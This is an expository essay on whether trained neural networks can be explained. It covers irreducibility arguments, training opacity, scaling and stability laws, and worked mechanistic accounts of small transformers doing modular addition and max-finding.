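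Some interpretability researchers argue that an explanation of a model should be measured against the record of its runs. An explanation of how the model works has to make sense of what happens in those runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the list of weights has 8 billion entries, but a record of its runs over 15 trillion tokens of training text would have about 2.4 × 10^23, assuming about two operations per parameter for each token.

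The full record of a model's computation can be compressed to the weights, the input text and the rules of arithmetic, which are enough to regenerate all of it. Going through that record would still take an enormous amount of work. An explanation should therefore let a person establish what the model does over many inputs with much less work. Researchers have made this idea exact for some small networks by using compact proofs.

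On this measure, an explanation can be useful even if it is longer than the thing it explains. Rule 90 can be written in eight bits, while the argument for jumping ahead takes a paragraph, but it saves half a million updates. The explanation of the XOR network is also longer than the network's nine numbers. People who worry that no description of a trillion weights could fit into a human mind are often thinking only of a list of those weights.

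### Are trained networks irreducible?

Some AI safety researchers argue that large networks will prove computationally irreducible because they resemble living systems. The ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues (2011) had argued that simplified models cannot predict in detail how an ecosystem will change, because they cannot skip the interactions that produce the change. Training, like evolution, produces systems with vast numbers of interacting parts that nobody designed, and developers release them into surroundings they cannot fully specify. If the comparison holds, the quickest way to find out what a model will do in a new situation is to put it in that situation. Studying its individual parts would yield few reliable predictions, although coarse models, such as those of game theory, might still provide some.

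However, biology also has some very good shortcuts. Whether a living system is predictable depends heavily on what someone wants to predict. Most sexually reproducing species, for example, have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, and the biologist Ronald Fisher gave a reason that does not require following a single animal. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are rarer than females, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and sons will become more common until the advantage disappears.

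Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* offers experimental support for irreducibility. He built grids in which each position applies one of two cellular automaton rules, and looked for an arrangement of rules that made a pattern survive for exactly 50 steps. A program changed one random position at a time and kept any change that did not make the result worse. It found many arrangements that worked, but most had no recognisable mechanism. A person can solve the same problem by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but the random search did not normally find this solution.

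Wolfram concludes that training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He compares it to building a wall from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available. He thinks researchers can trace every step of a trained network but should not expect a general account of it in human terms. He also thinks a system that is always understandable cannot make full use of computation.

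These experiments are good evidence that a search can find a messy solution when a neat one exists, but weaker evidence of irreducibility, which Wolfram infers largely from how complicated the solutions look. Rule 90 also looks random when it starts from a random row, yet six jumps are enough to skip 1,000 steps. His grids are also very different from an ordinary network trained by gradient descent on data full of regularities. Even irreducibility would leave room for some shortcuts, since Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, such as the one described by the gas laws. He considers it unclear whether the pockets in neural networks will concern anything people want to know.

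Irreducibility also does not apply neatly to a single run of a network. For Rule 30, it concerns how fast the work grows as n grows. When a language model predicts one token, its number of layers and maximum input length set a fixed limit on the work. In principle, a table could list the output for every possible input, as the four-row table does for XOR. Such a table would be too large to build, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. The practical question is whether another description gives the same outputs, or nearly the same, for much less work. Small models that imitate large ones often do, but they are not necessarily easier to understand.

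This answer does not cover everything chatbots do. A chatbot adds each token it produces to its text and then runs again, so the number of steps grows with the length of its answer. Suppose a chatbot is asked to write out Rule 30 row by row and makes no mistakes. If Rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can predict a distant row without doing about as much work as running the rule. But people can still understand what the chatbot is doing, because they know which rule it is applying and can check any row against the one before.

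To take a more familiar case, people who understand long multiplication perfectly still cannot say what the product of two 1,000-digit numbers is until somebody does the calculation. Irreducibility therefore limits prediction more than understanding. On Beisbart's account, the difficulty of inferring how other starting points would have turned out still counts as a kind of opacity, but it differs from not knowing what procedure a system follows. The argument from irreducibility threatens interpretability only if networks have no procedures that people can recognise, and the lack of a shortcut to a result does not show that they have none.

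### Understanding as compression

Having a shortcut to a process's results may be neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the process. Daniel Wilkenfeld ties the two closely together in *Understanding as compression* (2019). In his account, people understand something when they have compressed information about it into a small mental "kernel" from which they can generate the information they need. Someone who knows the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n understands these sums better than someone who has memorised a hundred of them, because the formula is shorter and gives more answers.

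A zip file is shorter than the original file and can be used to restore it exactly, but it explains nothing. Wilkenfeld's account avoids this apparent counterexample by requiring the compressed information to be mentally useful. Nobody can carry a zip file in their head and use it to answer questions. The same requirement rules out most compressed copies of a neural network as explanations, however small engineers make them.

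The requirement does not handle every case. A falling barometer is a short, convenient and fairly reliable guide to coming storms, but it does not explain them, because both the reading and the storm result from changes in the atmosphere. A person who knew only the rule about barometers might try to prevent a storm by forcing the needle up. Wilkenfeld could reply that such a person understands very little because the rule generates little information about storms. But the rule could be much more informative and still be wrong about the causes.

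The formula for the sum raises a milder version of the problem, because a student can use it correctly without knowing why it works. If the student writes the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row, and then again in reverse underneath, each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows total 100 × 101 and one row totals half of that. Including this argument makes the formula longer to state and does not speed up the calculation, but it lets the student work out the sum if the numbers go up in steps of three instead. Understanding seems to require knowing what the result depends on, which the shortest description may leave out.

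### Explanations that are partly false

Many proposed explanations of neural networks are approximations that work differently from the network. A common method fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input and presents the linear model's weights as the reasons for the network's output on that input. Critics object that this is a rationalisation, because the reasons belong to the linear model and not to the network.

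Will Fleisher answers this objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists often use models they know to be partly false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law helps people understand real gases because it leaves out details that usually make little difference and draws attention to those that matter. Fleisher argues that simplified explanations of AI systems can give real understanding in the same way.

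In the XOR network, for example, a linear approximation for inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 gives the output as the sum of the inputs. This is exact as long as the inputs are not negative and add up to no more than 1, but it is false for the network as a whole. Above 1, the second hidden unit switches on and begins to subtract from the output. When both inputs are 1, the approximation gives 2 and the network gives 0. Someone who knows about the second unit can use the approximation safely, because they know where it stops working and why.

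The comparison with physics is weakest when it comes to knowing where an approximation fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the temperature at which the gas liquefies, and they can explain the errors by the size and attraction of the molecules. For a large network, researchers may have no comparable theory of what the approximation omits. They can measure how often its output differs from the network's on a set of test inputs, but they cannot tell from a small average error whether the differences occur at random or all fall on one important kind of input.

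A substitute can also give the wrong reasons even if it is nearly always right about the outputs. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applications by postcode, and nearly everyone in the rejected areas has a low income. An explanation based on income would predict almost every decision. But an applicant who acted on it by finding a better-paid job would be rejected again, because only moving house would have helped. An idealisation like the ideal gas law omits some factors but keeps the ones that make the difference, whereas the income explanation omits the postcode. Fleisher's argument shows that a partly false explanation can still explain, but this defence covers only explanations that get the important factors right.

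The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected more generally that an explanation completely faithful to a model would just be the model again. But a structured system can be simplified without distortion. The rule that odd-numbered weights are 1 and even-numbered weights are −1 can exactly describe a billion weights, and jumping ahead in Rule 90 always gives the same result as running it step by step. If a system has no structure, or its structure is too complicated to state in full, people simplifying it have to choose which errors to accept.

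### Conditions for a shortcut to explain

A shortcut explains a network to someone only if that person can work out consequences from it, perhaps with pen and paper or a simple program, and see why they follow. A second neural network that predicts the first one's outputs in half the time is a shortcut for a computer, but it doesn't meet this condition. Whether a shortcut meets the condition depends on the person, as opacity does in Humphreys's definition. An explanation that uses Fourier transforms may be good for an engineer but useless to the engineer's customers.

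The quantities a shortcut mentions must also correspond to things in the network that affect the output in the way the shortcut describes. Researchers can check this by changing the network. If h2 in the XOR network cancels a count of two, then removing it should change the output for two 1s from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs the same. Removing h2 does have this effect. "The output is 1 if exactly one input is on" correctly describes the original network, but researchers couldn't use it to predict what removing h2 would do.

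A shortcut description must also hold for cases other than those that suggested it. Suppose a model correctly answers every multiplication problem up to 12 × 12. It might be multiplying or looking up answers in a memorised table, and both descriptions fit these results. Asking for 13 × 14 would help to distinguish them. One correct answer would not prove that the model multiplies, since it might have memorised that product too, but a long series of correct answers to unfamiliar problems would make a table very unlikely.

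Marr gives an example of a successful shortcut that failed on new cases. The psychologist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics, such as how often pairs of nearby points have the same brightness. This theory fitted a great deal of data, but Julesz himself found textures that people could not tell apart even though the statistics differed. Marr thought the visual system uses a rather messy collection of processes for grouping the parts of an image, and that the statistics only approximate their effects. He warned that a theory that usually predicts correctly may be quite different in nature from the true explanation.

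A shortcut can meet these conditions while covering only part of what a network does. The glider in the Game of Life is a good explanation of how one small group of cells moves, even if the rest of the grid is chaotic, provided people know to watch for collisions.

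## Explaining the parameters by how they were trained

Even if nobody can find a short description of a trained network, its training may have one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what every line does. But running the code produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, we understand neural networks best through their learning rules.

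### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference between the code and the weights by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go players have long tried to condense good play into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good Go have a long tail. A player who has learned any small number of them would still improve a great deal by learning the rest.

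The enormous number of possible games of Go, which they also mention, does not rule out a short strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With enough heaps, Nim has more positions than Go. But a player wins by always leaving heaps whose sizes, written in binary one above the other, have an even number of 1s in every column. The failure of the instruction books is better evidence, though not proof, that Go has no such rule.

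According to Lillicrap and Kording, most of the information a capable network needs is more like Go than tic-tac-toe. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a network has to learn them from data. The training code can be short because it leaves all this information out. Papers on famous networks likewise give a few equations for the design and the learning rule and only point to the data.

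Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to do likewise and ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They do not rule out a language that describes trained networks compactly, but they would expect programmers to be able to use it to write a strong Go-playing network without training one.

### The recipe as a description

The code, the training data and the random seed together determine the weights and so describe them exactly, but this description is long. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about 17 bits each, take up about 32 terabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The description is about 2,000 times as long as the list of weights, and it would still be far longer if the text were compressed.

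The recipe also has to specify the order in which the computer adds numbers, because computers round nearly every result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics chips split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training one network 1,000 times produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

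*OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit, adds that a run may repeat perfectly on one type of chip but give different results on another. Engineers can make training repeatable on a given system, even for very large models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 made its training deterministic from end to end.

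A recipe that regenerates every weight may still not explain how the network works. The nine-parameter XOR network counts the inputs that are on and cancels a count of two. Training a network of the same design on the same four examples could also produce these weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = ReLU(h1 + h2)

This network also gives the right answer for all four pairs, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them. When both inputs are 0.5, it outputs 0, whereas the counting network outputs 1. The code and the data are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which method a trained network uses. The difference comes from the starting weights, but someone who knows them would normally still have to run the training and examine the result.

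The recipe does explain why both networks output 0 when given two 1s, since training penalised every other answer. It can also explain why a language model writes better French than Icelandic, if its training data contained far more French. Lillicrap and Kording stress that the recipe is also more useful than the weights to someone building a network for a different task.

### How much depends on the seed

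Large networks are also sensitive to their starting weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The loss rose along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. Reordering the units to match the copies as closely as possible did not remove this rise, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, not just the same function with its units reordered. A small change made after only 0.5% of the training had much less effect.

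The copies nevertheless performed about equally well. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found a similar combination in language models. They compared 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs.

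But the models often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two models that choose each of four options equally often would give the same answer to five questions in eight. The code and data can therefore explain why a model of a given size scores about as well as it does, but often not why it chose a particular answer. Together with the random seed, they determine that answer but still don't explain it.

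### Training-opacity in a network with two parameters

Søgaard compares two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Explaining a model's answer by its training data is like appealing to the earlier patients. Søgaard thinks such explanations are unreliable for neural networks because the networks are training-opaque, meaning experts cannot tell by inspection how the data produced the parameters.

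He blames incremental training, because its result can depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each example moves it a fifth of the way towards a target. If the first target is 1 and the second is 0, the weight moves to 0.2 and then to 0.16. With the order reversed, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.2. Training a real network may involve millions of examples, some used several times, so even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque.

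Søgaard supports this with models that differ in how they learn. The frequencies in a Naive Bayes classifier are the same whatever order the examples come in, so they are easy to trace to the data. Perceptrons, an early type of linear classifier, are much simpler than deep networks, but Søgaard considers them training-opaque because they learn incrementally and the order of the examples affects the result. ID5R, an algorithm for building decision trees, also learns one example at a time, but it produces the same tree from the same examples in any order, so Søgaard does not consider its trees training-opaque.

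In the two-parameter case, much of the difficulty comes from Søgaard's assumption that nobody stored the order of the examples. Van der Wal and colleagues published their shuffled training data. With a record like that and the starting weights, anyone could replay the training of a two-parameter network and plot its path on paper. Such a record is not enough for a large network. Søgaard estimates that summarising the training of n parameters on m batches of data means covering at least m × n² interactions. For the largest models in *PolyPythias*, with 410 million parameters and 143,000 batches, that is about 2.4 × 10^22.

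Another of his examples shows a limit on what any training history can explain. A random number generator happens to produce, before any training, exactly the weights that another network reached by training. The two networks perform the same computation, so they are equally easy or hard to understand, although only one of them learned anything. A person who wants to know how the trained network works could study the untrained one instead, and would lose only the clues that the training history provides.

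### Why full access may not be enough

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask why training is hard to understand even for people who have the code, the data and every intermediate weight. They use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training, including large-scale features such as how quickly the loss falls. Their question is broader than Søgaard's, which is how the data led to the parameters. They attribute learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

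The result of training is sensitive to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl are mainly concerned with the distribution from which developers draw these weights. In one experiment they cite, changing one setting of the distribution determined whether a network learned at all, and in another it changed the error rate on new data by up to 12%. Meteorologists face a similar sensitivity, but they cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, so it is hard even to confirm that a weather model is right. Machine-learning researchers know the starting weights and the training rule exactly, but Stein and Raidl think they lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will lead to without doing the calculation, and to use this to get the behaviour they want.

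Training also involves feedback. The slope that gradient descent uses to adjust one weight depends on all the other weights, so changing the weights at one step alters the slopes for the next. In natural systems, feedback of this kind often prevents scientists from finding a formula for the system's path. Stein and Raidl suspect that it does the same in training, and that researchers therefore have to rely on experiments. Those experiments have problems too, such as vaguely defined concepts, designs that favour the researchers' own methods, and results that others cannot reproduce.

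The third property is sensitivity to the data, including their order. Networks that learned to classify simple shapes, such as squares and circles, before more varied ones differed in accuracy on new pictures from networks that did not. In another experiment, an invisible change to a single training image altered the model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl add that this sensitivity may prevent one explanation from covering many cases of training, but they know of no studies testing this.

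Stein and Raidl argue that developers cannot remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn. A network insensitive to its data, for example, could not learn from them. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that reducing opacity without building interpretable algorithms from the start might be "a pipe dream".

This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A property that cannot be removed can still become easier to understand. Stein and Raidl deny that learning opacity is a matter of human cognitive limits, but pragmatic understanding depends on what a scientist can anticipate, and scientists can anticipate more as theories improve.

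*The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 paper, makes the stronger claim that the optimisation of networks is essentially opaque, because researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find and can understand its features only afterwards. When Duede and Davey call the training procedure transparent, they mean the algorithm, whereas *The Opacity of Descent* is about the solutions the algorithm finds. Similarly, the later rows of the cellular automaton Rule 30 are hard to foresee even though its rules are clear.

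### Laws of training at a coarser grain

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that predicts averages and other aggregate quantities rather than individual weights, as physics does for gases. They call it learning mechanics. They consider a theory of every parameter in a practical network "all but hopeless".

The best-known regularities are scaling laws. As developers increase a model's size, data or computing power, its loss on new data falls predictably, following a power law. If each doubling in size cut the loss by 5%, ten doublings would reduce it to about 60% of its original value, and developers could estimate this before building the larger model. But they must first measure the rate on smaller models, because no theory can yet reliably derive it from the data and the design.

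Another regularity concerns how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Suppose the loss for one weight w is s·w²/2, where s measures the sharpness. The slope is then s·w. Each training step subtracts the slope times the step size η (eta), which multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 10, the multiplier is 0, and the weight reaches the lowest point in one step. With s = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so every step overshoots the lowest point and lands further from it. The boundary between shrinking and growing swings is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

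In experiments with three designs of image network, the greatest sharpness rose during training until it was close to 2/η, and then stayed there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The sharpness stops rising because the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but researchers cannot yet fully explain why it rises.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can predict what kind of solution training will find. For networks trained in this way, researchers can roughly predict how sharp the loss will be around the solution from the step size alone. Theory also predicts that scaling down a network's output makes its hidden units change more during training, so researchers have some control over whether it learns new features.

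Some of the guesswork that Stein and Raidl describe is disappearing too. The best step size usually changes as a network gets wider, and developers used to find it by trial and error. A theory of infinitely wide networks led to a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best step size nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and use it for a large one.

Training can follow simple laws even when weights affect each other's changes. In the network y = a·b·x, the change in each weight depends on the other, but a² − b² stays almost constant during training. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities for whole layers of weights, including in networks that use ReLU.

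### Whether the two views conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare what each side wants to predict. Stein and Raidl's argument is strongest for the detailed path of the weights, which Simon and colleagues do not expect to predict either. Stein and Raidl even suggest that finding the right level of coarse description might be promising. But they include large-scale features of training in learning opacity, so each law that successfully predicts such features removes some of the opacity they describe. Their doubts about reducing opacity in existing systems therefore look too pessimistic, at least for training.

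Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with gases applies to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of an animal's whole life. Trained networks also store many separate facts, and no average will show what a network has stored about balloons. This is a good objection to summarising what a model has learned in a few variables, but not to a law about its average loss, which can hold even if every network stores its facts differently.

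Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They hope it will support mechanistic interpretability as physics supports biology, partly by explaining how the mechanisms inside networks form. The training runs in *PolyPythias* illustrate how this might work. At around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, the models began to answer better than chance. Earlier research had found that induction heads, which help a language model continue patterns it has already seen in a text, form at about 2.5 billion tokens. The timing suggests that induction heads contribute to the improvement, but researchers could identify them only by looking inside the networks.

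## Small networks for which a short explanation has been found

Researchers have found explanations of the inner workings of a few small trained networks that fit on a page. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds whole numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This kind of addition works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, we subtract 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126 in ordinary arithmetic and 13 modulo 113.

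There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it indicated that 56 comes after 55. The network soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late success on new cases grokking.

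### Addition by rotation

The network places each number on a circle, but successive numbers are not next to each other as the hours are on a clock. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round, so the number a sits at 14a/113 of a turn, ignoring whole turns. The network represents this position by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle.

To place 55, we calculate 14 × 55 = 770, which is 6 × 113 + 92, so 55 is at 92/113 of a turn, or about 293°. In the same way, 71 is at 90/113 of a turn, or about 287°. Adding the two gives 182/113, which is one whole turn and 69/113 of another. The number 13 is at the same place, because 14 × 13 = 182.

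The network works with coordinates, not angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The coordinates are (0.39, −0.92) for 55 and (0.29, −0.96) for 71. The first identity gives 0.39 × 0.29 − 0.92 × 0.96 = −0.77, and the second gives −0.92 × 0.29 − 0.39 × 0.96 = −0.64. These are the coordinates of 13.

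The network then gives each possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 for 13 and lower for every other number, but 5 and 21 are only 1/113 of a turn away and score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on four more circles, with frequencies of 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five circles count equally, 13 gets 5 points, 5 and 21 get 1.4 each, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6. One line describes the whole method:

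score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies k

### The table, the weights and the formula

| Description | Contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 12,769 answers at 6.8 bits each | 87,000 bits |
| Weights | 227,000 numbers at 32 bits each | 7.3 million bits |
| Formula | Five frequencies and one expression | A few hundred bits |

The weights take up over 80 times as much space as a table of all the answers. The formula is hundreds of times shorter than the table and describes what the weights do, but the weights cannot be reconstructed from it. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million in all, and the formula only approximates them. With a suitable strength for each frequency, it accounts for 95% of their variation.

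The formula describes how this network computes the right answers. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if necessary" is shorter, and anyone could have written it down before training started, but it only specifies what the right answers are.

### How the researchers tested the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first took the weights that turn each number into coordinates and measured how strongly each of the 56 possible wave frequencies was present. Only six were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Random weights would have spread their strength over all 56.

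They then examined the weights that lead from the 512 hidden units to the scores. Ten fixed patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. As the identities predict, the hidden units' activations along these patterns closely followed the coordinates of a + b, which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. For 433 of the hidden units, a simple formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activation.

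A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so the researchers also tested the patterns by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the hidden units' activations raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. If the explanation had left out something essential, these replacements should have raised the loss much more.

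The explanation also helped account for the network's sudden success on new sums. The researchers measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on rotation, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed what was left of the memorised answers. The researchers' networks never made this jump without weight decay or a similar pressure.

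### A task with a short solution

Training produced this network's order, whereas the billion weights that alternate between 1 and −1 were an invented example. Nobody could keep 227,000 weights in mind, but a person who knows the formula can predict, for instance, that a network using only frequency 14 would barely distinguish 13 from 21.

At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could also have stored about 800,000 bits, nine times what the complete table needs. Its size therefore did not force it to learn a rule.

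However, modular addition has a short solution, unlike a list of birthdays. A simple task doesn't guarantee a network that people can explain, as the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network showed. Nanda and colleagues also note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger mechanisms for much harder tasks. Still, compact methods for arithmetic also occur in more general networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same method for sums, months and weekdays.

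### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks can do the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. They call the method of adding angles the Clock. It requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes possible. When they replaced attention with a fixed average, the network still learned to add, but by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

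An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. Consider the pairs of hours that add up to 6 modulo 12. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. These midpoints all lie on the line through 3, 9 and the centre, and pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line. The network can therefore average the two numbers' coordinates and find the nearest line. The region nearest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. Averaging doesn't require multiplication, and treating opposite slices alike requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

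The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, but the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8. Using several circles helps because different pairs are opposite each other on each circle. The Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In the Pizza, unlike in the Clock, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence. The network without attention measured 0.17 and the one with attention 0.85. Both were perfectly accurate, so their answers alone could not have revealed the difference. As the researchers gradually restored attention in a series of networks, the usual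 method changed from Pizza to Clock.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had clean circles, as did only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Their definition of a circle was strict, so some of these networks may use rougher versions of the same methods, but the short explanations had been confirmed for only a minority of the networks in these experiments.

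### Later corrections

The 2023 work described what went into the hidden layer and what came out, but not how the units turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They showed that each hidden unit acts like one of the thin rectangles that students draw under a curve to estimate its area. The exact area is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), since their networks added modulo 59 rather than 113. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles' total area came within 3% to 5% of the exact area.

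The Pizza formula was incomplete. The hidden units averaged coordinates as the Pizza requires, but the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the final scores and the Pizza formula for only 86%. Most units also responded weakly at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the scores for pairs on opposite sides of the circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly gives some answers higher scores than others, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency.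 The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Raising the modulus from 100 to 10,000 makes the table of answers 10,000 times as long, but only about doubles the number of frequencies needed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They analysed hundreds of networks, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the hidden units in that Clock network also receive a plain sum of coordinates, as in the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) seems to provide evidence against this. Its networks, which add modulo 31, scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the distance scale, well into the Clock's range.

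These results need not conflict, because the distance scale measures a network's outputs, and Yip and colleagues had already found Clock-like outputs in a network that works like a Pizza inside. A formula's good fit to the scores is also weak evidence for that formula, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* calculates that each formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores generated by the other. These corrections have changed the account of how the network combines two numbers, but not the findings about circles and frequencies.

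Whether a network's weights look orderly can depend on how we list the numbers it works with. For multiplication modulo 113, earlier researchers listed them in the usual order and found that networks seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that only a few frequencies remain once we list the numbers as powers of a fixed number instead. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, we add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way and then rotates around circles as before.

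### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work an explanation saves in checking what a network does. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy and measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

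The simplest proof runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers, which requires no understanding of the network. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations.

The researchers found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the inputs are 5, 40, 41 and 43, then 43 gets about 90% of the attention, 41 gets 8% and 40 gets 2%. The networks can make mistakes when the largest numbers are close together, because those numbers then share the attention more evenly.

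Knowing how the network works let the researchers skip most of the inputs. For example, they showed that a network that is right about certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, must also be right about more varied lists made from the same numbers. This reduced the proof to about 2^25 (34 million) operations and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Proofs that used more of the explanation took only about 2^21 (two million) operations. One guaranteed 70.2%, but others guaranteed much less, and some almost nothing. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies in all and checked their method on another 604 networks that handled lists of other lengths.

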